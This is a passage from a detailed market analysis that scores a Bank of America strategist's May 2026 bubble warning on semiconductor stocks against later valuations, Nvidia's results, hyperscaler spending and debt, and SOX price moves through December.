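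That August reading was the eleventh week of the sell signal that had begun in May, though some reports treated it as a new event. *BofA’s Hartnett says rotate into defensives as sell signal returns* (2026) called it the first sell signal since 2021, but the previous one had ended only in March.

The 2–3% fall did not come on schedule. In late July, two months after the signal, global stocks were close to a record high, 金融界 reported. US and European shares both set records in the week to 7 August, according to 金融界's *反向指标拉响警报！美银牛熊信号触及2021年以来最高纪录* (2026). The S&P 500 must then have been above its end-of-May record of 7,580, and so at least 1.4% higher than on 22 May. A loss of the usual size by the three-month mark, 22 August, would have required an abrupt drop in the remaining two weeks.

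The May signal was probably a miss by the bank's own measure. That would mean stocks fell after 10 of 18 signals, lowering the hit rate to 56%. If stocks fall in a third of three-month periods, the chance of getting a record this good by luck would rise from 2.7% to 4.3%. Two misses in a row would not show that the indicator had stopped working, because even a signal that is right 60% of the time misses twice in a row about one time in six.

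Wenger (2026) reports in *Stock Market Outlook* that US stocks set another record on Tuesday 6 October. The signal ended the following week, when the indicator fell from 8.1 to 7.4. Fewer national markets were trading above their averages, hedge funds were betting against the S&P 500 and oil, and less money was going into risky bonds. The Nasdaq 100 lost nearly 6% that week, its worst since the tariff shock of April 2025.

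Investors had hardly sold, however. 许 reports that stock funds took in $64.4 billion in the latest week, and money was still flowing into technology. The bank's private clients held a record 66.4% of their assets in stocks, up from 65.7% in May. Professional managers' preference for technology stocks was the strongest since August 2020. The indicator had dropped out of its danger zone largely because markets had weakened. The crowded holdings it was supposed to warn about were still there, and Hartnett stayed defensive.

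The breadth rule was again short of a buy signal. About a week after the S&P 500's record, a net 52% of national indexes were below both averages, the most since April 2025. Hartnett estimated that stocks in the United States, Taiwan and Brazil would have to fall another 6–10% to bring the figure to 88%.

A larger decline did follow, and by 19 November the S&P 500 was below its level of 22 May. An investor who sold on the signal and stayed out for six months could have bought back at a lower price. But the bank's record covers only two to three months, and the signal had been over for nearly five weeks.

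It is also hard to give the indicator much credit for that decline, because a sell signal was on for about 35 of the 43 weeks from 17 December 2025 to mid-October 2026. When a signal is on that often, most falls will come during or soon after one, whether or not the indicator can predict anything.

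## Whether profits supported the prices

None of the warning signs in Hartnett's May notes depends on chip companies' profits. The best argument against calling the rally a bubble is that expected profits had risen about as fast as share prices, so investors in May were paying roughly as much for a dollar of expected profit as they had in January.

### Prices and expected earnings

The standard measure is the price-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by a year's earnings per share. For fast-growing companies, analysts usually use the earnings they expect over the next year. A price can then rise for two reasons:

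price = price-earnings ratio × expected earnings per share

If buyers are getting carried away, prices should rise faster than expected earnings. Benzinga's *The AI Bubble That Isn't* (2026) reported that Vivek Arya, Bank of America's chip analyst, put the SOX at 25.6 times expected earnings in late May, about the same as in January. The SOXX fund gained about 80% over those months, so expected earnings must have risen by about 80% too. Arya called the rally "earnings-led".

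The companies had already earned record profits before the spring. In *SOX index pauses for breath ahead of Nvidia results after massive surge*, Mould (2026) calculated that the combined sales of the 30 companies in the SOX rose 30% in 2025 to $784 billion, and their net profit rose 61% to $269 billion, the sixth annual record in a row. Mould put the index at 26 times forecast earnings for 2026, 19 times for 2027 and 17 times for 2028.

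The S&P 500's technology sector, which includes the large US chip companies, provides the closest comparison with March 2000. Yardeni QuickTakes' *US MARKET CALL* (2026) gives the sector's ratio for that month and for early July 2026.

| Shares | When | Price / expected earnings | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOX | Late May 2026 | 25.6 | Benzinga |
| S&P 500 chip companies | Early July 2026 | 18.4 | Yardeni QuickTakes |
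| S&P 500 technology sector | Early July 2026 | 22.2 | Yardeni QuickTakes |
| S&P 500 technology sector | Dotcom peak | 55.0 | Yardeni QuickTakes |

At the dotcom peak, the S&P 500 traded at 25 times expected earnings and the technology sector at 55 times. If the sector's multiple had fallen to 25, the sector would have lost 55% of its value even if its earnings had held up. In July 2026, the S&P 500 traded at 20.4 times expected earnings and the SOX at 25.6 times, so the SOX would fall 20% if its multiple dropped to the S&P 500's and its earnings held up. Cisco traded at more than 150 times earnings in 2000, Phillips reported, compared with 11 to 26 times expected earnings for the leading chip companies in June 2026.

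### Who thought the prices were justified

Arya expected the market for AI data centers to grow from $264 billion in 2025 to about $1.7 trillion in 2030. He held to his view when chip stocks fell in July, calling the drop a summer reset. Chisholm, the Fidelity strategist, argued that the gains in Nvidia and Micron matched their earnings growth. David Sekera, chief US market strategist at the research firm Morningstar, considered the technology rally justified and Nvidia still undervalued, according to the firm's *Markets Brief* (2026).

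Others at Arya's bank were more cautious. Bank of America advised clients in June to take profits after counting 70% of its bear-market signposts as met. These signposts are conditions that have often come before long falls in US stocks. They concern the whole market, while Arya was estimating what chip companies would earn, so the advice did not directly contradict him.

Arya's figures also vary a lot from company to company.

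| Company | Price / 2026 earnings | Price / 2027 earnings | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 8.8 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Nvidia | 25.2 | 17.5 | 33.6 |
| Broadcom | 32.8 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| AMD | 64.6 | 36.3 | 30.2 |
| Intel | 108.3 | 76.7 | 24.9 |
| Arm | 153.1 | 109.7 | 71.5 |

Of the 15 companies Benzinga listed, twelve had a price-to-earnings ratio above their own five-year average on forecast earnings for 2026, and nine still did on forecasts for 2027. The claim that chip stocks were cheap therefore rests largely on Nvidia and Micron. It still matters, because they are two of the biggest companies in the industry, but it does little to justify the price of Intel or Arm.

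Real Investment Advice complained in May that the companies with the worst fundamentals were leading the rally, and the figures partly support this. Intel fits that description, since it traded at 108 times expected earnings. But Real Investment Advice's most dramatic example was Micron, which doesn't fit because analysts expected its earnings per share to grow by about 170% a year between 2025 and 2027.

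Arya and Sekera, both optimists about AI, disagreed about Micron. On Arya's figures it was the cheapest of the 15 companies, at 6.9 times earnings, while Sekera thought its shares and those of Sandisk, another memory-chip maker, had "run up too far". Sekera considers memory a commodity part of the industry, where customers can easily switch suppliers, so suppliers can rarely keep their prices high for long. Whether Micron's shares are cheap depends almost entirely on how long it can sustain those earnings.

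### Nvidia's results

The forecasts for 2026 turned out to be too low, at least for Nvidia, the largest company. In May, according to Morningstar, Nvidia indicated that its revenue would exceed $300 billion in the financial year to January 2027. It took in nearly that much in the first three quarters.

| Nvidia, $ billion | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
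|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.0 | 96.2 | 115.8 |
| Operating income | 36.0 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
| Net income | 31.9 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Gross margin | 73.4% | 75.0% | 74.8% |

Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, and its profit slightly more than doubled. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of the latest quarter's revenue. Nvidia's net income was 56% of its revenue, whereas many companies with soaring share prices in the dotcom years had no profits.

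Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in its next quarter, 12% more than in the quarter before, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. But the new quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would rise by only 4%. Nvidia also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to drop to 71–72%, which would leave gross profit per week about the same. Nvidia usually beats its own forecasts, so growth may not slow that sharply.

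Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers meanwhile rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. By Nvidia's forecast, the products it sells in the next quarter will cost it about $37 billion, so the commitments equal more than ten quarters of such costs. The increase could reflect Nvidia's confidence in future orders, but it could also leave the company paying for parts it cannot sell if orders fall.

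The results carry a caveat because Nvidia told regulators on 4 December that it could not file its full quarterly report on time. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), the company cited a board investigation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive, as well as weaknesses in its internal controls. It said these weaknesses had not caused errors in its earlier accounts. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) cited a Reuters report that staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission were examining possible accounting issues. The commission has not found any wrongdoing.

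Nvidia closed at $125.53 on 20 November, which was 11.6 times the $10.80 per share it would earn in four quarters like the latest. In May investors had paid about 25 times expected earnings for 2026. After May, Nvidia's profits rose as forecast, but its shares fell, partly because of the investigations.

### How a low ratio can mislead

A low price-earnings ratio can mean that a share is cheap, or that investors expect earnings to fall. In an industry with booms and busts, shares often look cheapest just before a bust, when earnings are highest.

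Suppose a chip company has revenue of $100 a share and costs of $50, so it earns $50 a share. At a share price of $500, its price-earnings ratio is 10. Then new factories increase the supply of chips, and the company has to cut its prices by a quarter, while the number of chips it sells and its costs stay the same.

| | Boom | After the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per share | $100 | $75 |
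| Costs per share | $50 | $50 |
| Earnings per share | $50 | $25 |
| Ratio at a share price of $500 | 10 | 20 |
| Share price at a ratio of 10 | $500 | $250 |

Earnings have halved while the share price has stayed the same, so the price-to-earnings ratio has doubled from 10 to 20. An investor who bought because the share cost only 10 times earnings paid 20 times what the company earns in a normal year. If other investors will still pay only 10 times earnings, the share price will halve too.

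The 50% margin in the example is close to what analysts expected of real chip companies. Yardeni QuickTakes calculated from their estimates that chip companies in the S&P 500 would keep a record 50.3% of revenue as profit over the following year. Ed Yardeni rejected the comparison with 2000 but suggested that the bubble might be in those expected margins. Analysts also expected technology companies' earnings to grow by 43.5% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, earnings would roughly triple in three years and grow sixfold in five.

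Yardeni noted that investors also seemed to have doubts, since they were paying only 18.4 times expected earnings for the chip companies. That makes a bubble in the price-to-earnings ratio less likely, but it would not protect shareholders if earnings fell.

Some of those earnings come from a shortage. A price index for semiconductors fell for almost 30 years before jumping recently, according to Goldman Sachs data that 许 reported. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more capacity and customers to use fewer chips. During a shortage, customers may also order twice as many chips as they need and cancel later. Charles Lemonides of the investment firm Valueworks told Bloomberg in August that chip companies' margins were "so out of sync with historic norms" that they would probably shrink.

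Mould found few signs in May that this had begun. Chip companies were investing far less relative to their sales than at past peaks, so they did not seem to be building too many factories. Their inventories had risen slightly, but were still below the levels seen before the SOX nearly halved in 2022. Micron and the other two large DRAM makers were also discussing two-year contracts, which would delay the effect of a fall in memory prices.

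Still, the SOX's price in May depended on high profits lasting. The index cost 17 times earnings even on the forecasts for 2028. If profits reached that level and stayed there, shareholders would earn about 6% a year on the May price (1/17), hardly more than the 5% they could get from thirty-year government bonds. To earn much more than that, they needed profits to keep growing after 2028, in an industry that has rarely grown for that long without a slump.

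### The customers' side of the accounts

Most of the profit that chip companies make from AI comes from their customers' spending on data centers. Accounting rules make such a building boom look especially profitable while it lasts, because the seller records the revenue right away while the buyer spreads the cost over several years.

A cloud company might buy $100 of chips and expect to use them for five years. If the chip company's margin is 50%, it reports a profit of $50 at once, while the buyer spreads the cost and reports only $20 of it each year. In the first year the two companies together report $30 more profit, even if no one has yet paid to use the chips. The buyer reports the other $80 of the cost over the next four years, so the profits hold up in the long run only if users eventually pay enough to cover those costs.

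Users are already paying a lot. Yicai reported that in the quarter to September, Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% from a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Google Cloud grew 103%. Google Cloud had an operating margin of 36%. Microsoft had signed contracts for $677 billion of future revenue, up 73% from a year before. But OpenAI probably accounts for a large part of that, and it depends on investors for cash.

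But spending has grown faster. The three cloud businesses had combined revenue of about $110 billion in the quarter, up 56%. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion, up 84%. These four are the largest hyperscalers, the companies that build the biggest data centers. Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets, such as buildings and computers.

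| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Free cash flow, quarter to September |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow was negative $26 billion in one quarter. Some of the shortfall was unrelated to building data centers, such as a $5.2 billion European Union fine that Alphabet paid. Microsoft had a surplus partly because other companies delivered computing capacity late, which also led Microsoft to cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion.

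The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the last three months, about what they spent in the previous quarter. Chip companies' sales to them can't keep growing quickly unless total spending rises again in 2027.

### How much the hyperscalers have to borrow

Hartnett quoted analysts' forecasts for the hyperscalers in two of his October notes, which 卜 and 许 reported. Adding the hyperscalers' capital spending to their free cash flow gives the cash their businesses bring in.

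| $ billion | 2024 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 240 | 807 | 1,160 |
| Free cash flow | +240 | −63 | −163 |
| Cash from the business | 480 | 744 | 997 |
| Share of spending it covers | 200% | 92% | 86% |

By the end of October, Hartnett's figures for 2027 had risen to $1.2 trillion of spending and a $180 billion shortfall. Bank of America's chip team gave a higher figure in July, nearly $1.5 trillion by 2027, but Reuters' *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026) shows that this figure covered cloud and AI spending worldwide.

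Both sides can use these forecasts. The hyperscalers still fund about 90% of their spending from their own businesses, so if lenders refused them money, the boom would slow but not stop. But in 2024 they had twice as much cash as they needed, and they no longer have that surplus. S&P Global Ratings expects a group of six hyperscalers that includes Oracle and SpaceX to spend more than they bring in during both 2026 and 2027, and does not expect their cash flow to recover until 2029.

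The hyperscalers have covered the shortfall by borrowing and selling shares. 卜 reported that they had issued $182 billion of debt in 2026 by late October, compared with $17 billion in 2024. They had also sold $89 billion of shares, most of them presumably in Alphabet's $85 billion sale in June. Share buybacks had fallen from $105 billion in 2024 to a rate of about $14 billion a year. They raised several times the shortfall forecast for 2026, so they were probably also raising money for 2027 spending.

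Highly rated bonds from US technology companies had performed worse against other highly rated bonds than at any time in 30 years. Yet Hartnett called them "diamonds in the rough" and saw a buying opportunity. He evidently thought companies such as Meta and Amazon would repay their debts, and that their need to borrow was mainly a problem for shareholders.

### CoreWeave and Oracle

Smaller and more indebted companies are less able to withstand disappointing results. CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents out the computing power. Oracle, an older software company, has borrowed heavily to build data centers. Hartnett pointed to both in mid-October, after the worst week of the year for AI debt.

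CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to prices that implied investors seriously doubted they would be repaid. 许 reported that the cost of insuring the company's debt for five years implied a 63% chance of default, or about 18% a year. Traders usually assume that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, so this insurance should cost about 12% of the debt each year. CoreWeave's bond due in 2031 carried a similar premium, at one point yielding 11 percentage points more than US government bonds.

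The 63% is probably too high as a forecast, because sellers of such insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect. But a company that has to borrow at those rates can hardly afford many more chips.

The cost of insuring Oracle's debt had also risen sharply, while the average for highly rated technology companies had barely moved. So in October lenders were worried about particular borrowers rather than the whole industry.

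This matters to Nvidia more than CoreWeave's size would suggest. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center products to hyperscalers in its latest quarter and $47.5 billion to other customers, which include industrial firms and AI cloud companies like CoreWeave. Sales to hyperscalers had grown by about 70% in a year, while sales to the others had almost tripled. Nvidia's data center sales were therefore growing fastest in the group that includes its financially weakest customers.

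### Which figures would decide it

In October, Hartnett proposed using the price of chips as a test. If it kept rising, he expected investors to return to technology stocks. If it fell, he expected AI companies to find borrowing harder and the growth in capital spending to peak. Chip prices are a good early measure because they affect profits before most other figures, but they don't measure whether users will pay enough for AI.

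| Figure | Would support the profits argument | Would support the bubble argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to January 2027 | About $150 billion, which would match the last quarter's 20% growth per week | $125 billion or less, which would mean no growth per week |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending plans for 2027 | $1.16 trillion or more | About $800 billion, the same as in 2026 |
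| Cloud revenue | Grows faster than capital spending | Keeps growing more slowly |
| Chip companies' inventories and unpaid customer bills | Grow no faster than sales | Grow faster than sales |
| AI companies' debt | CoreWeave can borrow at lower rates | The strain spreads to Meta, Amazon or Alphabet |

Mould recommended watching customers' unpaid bills together with inventories, because a company can raise its sales for a while by shipping goods that customers have not paid for and may not need. Mould found neither alarming in May.

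If the hyperscalers cut capital spending, the chip companies that make up the SOX would lose orders, but the hyperscalers, which are not in the index, would have more cash and less need to borrow.

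## What prices did after the warning

In the month after Hartnett's second note, chip stocks rose another 20%. They then lost more than 40% of their value by 20 November. On 4 December the SOX stood 23% below its level of 22 May, while the S&P 500 was about 2% lower.

### Closing prices

| Date | SOX | Change from 22 May | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,083.13 | −42% | About 6,850 |
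| 30 March 2026 | About 7,200 | −41% | About 6,350 |
| 14 May (first note) | At most 12,142 | About 0% | About 7,500 |
| 22 May (second note) | About 12,200 | | 7,473.47 |
| 5 June | 12,220.76 | 0% | – |
| 22 June | 14,634.72 (record) | +20% | – |
| 30 June | About 14,250 | +17% | 7,499.36 |
| 7 July | About 12,000 | −2% | – |
| 14 August | About 12,240 | 0% | Above 7,580 a week earlier |
| 6 October | 13,217.82 | +8% | Record |
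| 16 October | 11,137.29 | −9% | – |
| 4 November | 10,268.65 | −16% | 7,688.62 |
| 5 November | 9,011.14 | −26% | 7,353.73 |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | −31% | At least 10% below its peak |
| 2 December | 9,626.80 | −21% | – |
| 3 December | 10,002.29 | −18% | About 7,400 |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | −23% | About 7,290 |

EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) gives the closes for 31 December, 20 November and 2 December. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, gives the June record and the last two closes. The close for 22 May is inferred from an undated Investing.com page, *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)*. The trading range on that page, 12,548 to 12,933, fits 26 May, the next trading day, when the index rose 5.5%. The table shows the day's high for 14 May, from TradingView's *NASDAQ SOX*, so the close may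 have been a little lower.

The SOX levels for 30 and 31 March are estimates. The index gained 87.75% in the second quarter and 101.14% in the first half of the year, according to 金融界's *道指再创新高，芯片股卷土重来，闪迪半年飙涨857%、费城半导体指数翻倍* (2026). The second-quarter gain implies a level of about 7,590 on 31 March. The chip fund SMH rose 5.8% that day from its low for the year, according to ConvexTrade's *Semiconductors (SMH) in 2026*. If the SOX rose by as much, it closed at about 7,200 on 30 March.

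The SOXX fund is the best guide to prices in mid-August. It lost 14.1% between the end of June and 14 August, according to ETFreplay's *SOXX* (2026). Another undated Investing.com page, *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)*, lists a slightly higher SOX level of 12,621, which is also consistent with mid-August.

### The summer: a record and two sharp falls

Chip stocks were already making very large daily moves before Hartnett's first note. *Semiconductor rebound fuels fresh record highs* (2026) reported that the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk gained 15% and 17% on 8 May. On 26 May, the first trading day after the second note, the SOX rose 5.5%. *Stock Market Update* linked that day's gains in the wider market to chip stocks and to cheaper oil, as a peace deal with Iran looked close.

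According to Barchart, the SOX fell 10.3% on 5 June. That took it back almost exactly to its 22 May level. It recovered within two weeks and set its record on 22 June. The next day it was down 7% in early trading, 第一财经's *费城半导体指数重挫7%* (2026) reported.

Even so, the second quarter was the index's best on record, going back to 1994. Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026) attributed the gain to demand from AI companies, above all for memory chips. The companies buying those chips did much worse. Vanguard calculated that AI companies other than the hyperscalers returned 100% in the first half of 2026, while the seven largest US technology companies lost 1%.

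By 7 July the SOX was back at about 12,000, and in mid-August it was barely higher. Three times in the summer it returned to roughly its level when Hartnett published his notes.

### October and November: three bad weeks

The SOX fell for eight consecutive trading days up to 16 October, losing 15.7%. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) cites Reuters as saying this was its longest losing run since October 2008. The cause is not obvious. The International Monetary Fund warned that month that AI assets could fall if investment or profits disappointed, but did not offer this as an explanation for the decline. Lenders were also growing nervous about AI companies' debt.

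The reported cause of the next fall was political. Democrats did well in the midterm elections on 3 November, and investors feared that new Democratic governors would pause the construction of data centers, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. The SOX lost 12.25% on 5 November, its largest one-day fall since March 2020. AMD and Micron each fell by about 17% and Nvidia by 9%, International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) reported. (Some accounts give 11.48% for the index, but that does not match the two closing prices.)

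The timing is a little odd for a reaction to an election. Investors knew most of the results on 4 November, when US stocks rallied strongly, but sold a day later. The SOX, however, fell 3.1% on 4 November, so chip investors may have seen the problem first. EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) records a strong rebound on the morning of 6 November, and by 12 November the index had regained about 17%.

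It then lost 20% in six trading days, including 10.7% on 20 November alone. Nvidia was in turmoil over the investigations into it, and Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive. Chip stocks rose sharply when the company reinstated Huang on 23 November, but lost most of the gain the next day. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) found no similar swing since the US government paused its tariffs in April 2025.

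The 6.4% drop on 4 December followed a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. According to Ehsan, the Wall Street Journal put that revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below OpenAI's target. Nvidia had also said it would file its quarterly report late.

None of these triggers were among the symptoms Hartnett listed in May. He deserves some credit on the election, since he argued in his first note that only politics or the bond market could end the boom, but he didn't mention limits on data centers.

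### Scoring the warning

Hartnett gave no price target or deadline, so the result depends on when one checks.

| Time after the note | SOX since first note | SOX since second note | S&P 500 since second note |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | +11% (17 June) | +20% (22 June) | About 0% (30 June) |
| Three months | +1% to +4% (mid-August) | 0% to +3% (mid-August) | At least +1% (7 August) |
| Six months | −16% (13 November) | −31% (20 November) | −6% (24 November) |
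| Latest close | −23% (4 December) | −23% (4 December) | −2% (4 December) |

Selling chip stocks on the warning would have looked badly wrong after one month, made almost no difference after three, and looked right after six. The notes came out a week apart, but the six-month loss is almost twice as large when measured from the second. The market was so unstable that moving the starting date by a few days could greatly change the result.

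An investor who sold everything on 22 May missed a further 20% gain to the June record but avoided a 31% loss by 20 November. The SOX was then 43% below its record and would have to rise 74% to reach it again.

Hartnett did not tell clients to sell everything, though. He suggested "taking some off table". Suppose someone had $100 in chip stocks on 22 May and sold $30 worth:

| Value of the original $100 | Sold nothing | Sold 30% | Sold everything |
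|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | $120 | $114 | $100 |
| 20 November | $69 | $78 | $100 |
| 4 December | $77 | $84 | $100 |

A client who followed the advice in this way was $6 worse off at the peak but $7 better off in December, before interest on the cash. The benefit was modest, given that the warning had compared chip stocks with the Mississippi Bubble.

Hartnett's original timing was better than his revised one. He first suggested selling in early June, then moved the date up to 22 May in his second note. The SOX touched 13,998 in the first week of June, less than 5% below its eventual high, according to Barchart. Selling on 22 May gave up the chance of that higher price, although a client who waited until 5 June got no more than the 22 May price.

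### Whether it was a crash

Greenwood and colleagues define a crash as a fall of 40% from a peak. On daily closing prices, the SOX passed that mark on 20 November, five months after its record. On month-end prices, it fell by only about a third, from about 14,250 in June to somewhere near 9,500 in November, so a study that used only monthly prices would not yet count it as a crash.

SMH, which holds much more Nvidia, lost 26% between the end of May and 4 December, similar to the SOX's 27% loss.

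The SOX also kept much of its gain. On 4 December it was still 32% higher than at the start of the year, while the S&P 500 was up about 7%. Most investors who lost money had bought after the third week of April, when the SOX first closed above 10,000.

The comparison with 1720 had been prompted by a 62% gap between the SOX and its 200-day average. That gap was gone, partly because prices had fallen and partly because the average had risen. The average was about 7,500 in mid-May, and even on 20 November the SOX was well above that level. A rough estimate from the closes in the table puts the average at about 11,000 in early December, which would leave the SOX about 15% below it.

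A fall of this size is also less unusual for chip stocks than for most others. ETFreplay puts SOXX's annual volatility over the previous year at 44%, compared with 13% for the S&P 500. If daily moves were independent and the index had no tendency to rise or fall, it would still lose 31% or more over six months about one time in eight, so one correct warning is weak evidence that the method behind it works.

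### Whether the losses spread

In October they hardly did. Suppose that chip companies make up 15% of the S&P 500 (Nvidia alone was 9% in May) and that they move in line with the SOX. Each 1% fall in the SOX would then take 0.15% off the S&P 500 if no other share moved. A larger fall in the S&P 500 would mean that other shares fell too.

| Period | SOX | S&P 500 | S&P 500's fall for each 1% off the SOX |
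|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 19 October | −14.4% | −1.6% | 0.11% |
| 5 November | −12.25% | −4.4% | 0.36% |
| 24 November | −7.9% | −2.7% | 0.35% |
| 4 December | −6.4% | −1.5% | 0.23% |

In October other shares rose slightly on balance, which fits Bianco's finding that AI stocks and the rest of the index had begun to move in opposite directions. But on 5 November all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell, and the VIX jumped 70% to 28.18, its highest close since late March, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). The fund manager Jay Hatfield called the selloff "a true panic" and blamed it entirely on chip stocks.

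The spread was milder by December. The Russell 2000, an index of small US companies, fell only 0.3% on the 4th. Technology was not the main cause of the Dow's 1,100-point drop on November 19, so chips don't explain all of the wider market's moves that month.

From 22 May to 4 December, the S&P 500 lost about 2.4%. By the same measure, chip stocks alone would have lowered the index by about 3.5%, so the rest of it gained a little. Investors who left the US stock market altogether because of Hartnett's warning avoided a small loss and earned some interest, but they missed the record highs in August and October.

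### What fund managers did

Professional investors were most enthusiastic about technology just before the sharpest falls. The share of fund managers overweight in technology exceeded the share underweight by 37 percentage points in October and 12 in November, the steepest monthly drop since June 2006, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026).

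The managers answered between 6 and 12 November, just after the plunge of the 5th, so many were reacting to losses they had already suffered. In May 11% had picked an AI bubble as the biggest danger to markets, and in November 34% named it as a major risk. Another 31% named a credit event, such as a missed debt payment, at one of the hyperscalers. More than half (52%) expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and 38% thought companies were investing too much in AI.

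Hartnett, using his contrarian method, treats such a rush to sell as a step towards a buying opportunity. Anyone who bought chip stocks for that reason when the survey closed lost 20% in six trading days. The managers who sold late still did better than those who held on, at least until the decline ended.

Hartnett did not take the survey as a signal to buy. Bloomberg quoted him summarizing the results as "Euphoria on boom & AI over", but he was more concerned that only 3% of the managers expected a recession.

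### How his advice changed

Hartnett grew more cautious. In May he wanted clients to take some profits while prices were still rising. In August he told them to move into defensive stocks, meaning shares of companies whose sales hold up in a recession. He stayed defensive in October after the sell signal ended, although he saw value in the bonds of the strongest technology companies.

By 4 December Hartnett was warning of a hard landing, a sharp economic slowdown that stock prices did not yet reflect. He and his colleagues noted that investors had withdrawn large sums from both stocks and bonds at the market lows of 2018, 2020 and 2022. In the week to 2 December, investors withdrew $12 billion from bond funds but added $22 billion to stock funds, so he concluded that the market had not yet reached a comparable low.

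Three past lows are few, and the same reasoning had made him miss the start of the spring rally.

Hartnett's explanation of what might cause the slowdown starts with AI debt. 方 (2026), in *美銀示警AI信用風險 建議維持避險立場靜待聯準會政策明朗*, reports that Hartnett was watching the prices of memory chips, other chips and tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. Companies have borrowed against assets whose value depends on these prices. If prices fall, the collateral covers less of the debt and lenders become reluctant to renew their loans. Borrowers then buy fewer chips, which pushes prices down further.

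He also expected the US government to issue $2 trillion of bonds, companies to issue $2 trillion of highly rated bonds, and AI companies to issue $500 billion of shares and debt. Investors may demand higher yields to buy that much, even while the economy slows. Before becoming optimistic again, he wanted to see the Federal Reserve stop raising rates, the danger of AI defaults fade, and inflation cool without a recession.

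His main worry had therefore changed since May, from a boom that was driving up inflation to a slump that investors were ignoring. The first could lead to the second if rising rates ended the boom. But his recommendation stayed cautious even as his reason for it changed, and he still had not said when clients who sold in May should buy back.

Other strategists disagreed. *BofA-Hartnett* (2026) noted that Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley had told investors earlier that week to buy stocks because the next phase of the bull market was beginning. Wilson expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates by less than many feared. The average Wall Street forecast for 2027 implied a rise of more than 13%.

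### His earlier calls

Hartnett has been early or wrong before. He was broadly bearish in 2023, when the S&P 500 rose 24% and SOXX gained 67%. Bloomberg reported that he had become more neutral by May 2024.

Hartnett's March 2024 warning is the closest precedent for the one in 2026. He used "abnormal times" to describe the surge in the whole stock market, not the 36% gap in chip stocks, and he did not tell clients to sell. Benzinga reports that he recommended "cynical bullishness", which meant holding stocks until the day before the Federal Reserve's first rate cut. He expected extreme euphoria by then, probably with the S&P 500 at 25 times expected earnings instead of 23.

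That plan worked quite well at first for chip stocks. The first cut came in September 2024. SOXX gained about 2% in the six months to the end of that month and lost 18% in the next six. But the plan didn't say when to buy back in, and an investor who sold then and never returned missed a gain of roughly 180% by the end of June 2026.

Hartnett's clearest success was his prediction that stocks outside the United States would do better than US stocks in 2025. They beat the S&P 500 by more than ten percentage points in dollar terms. He was choosing between two groups of stocks, so he did not have to predict when either would peak.
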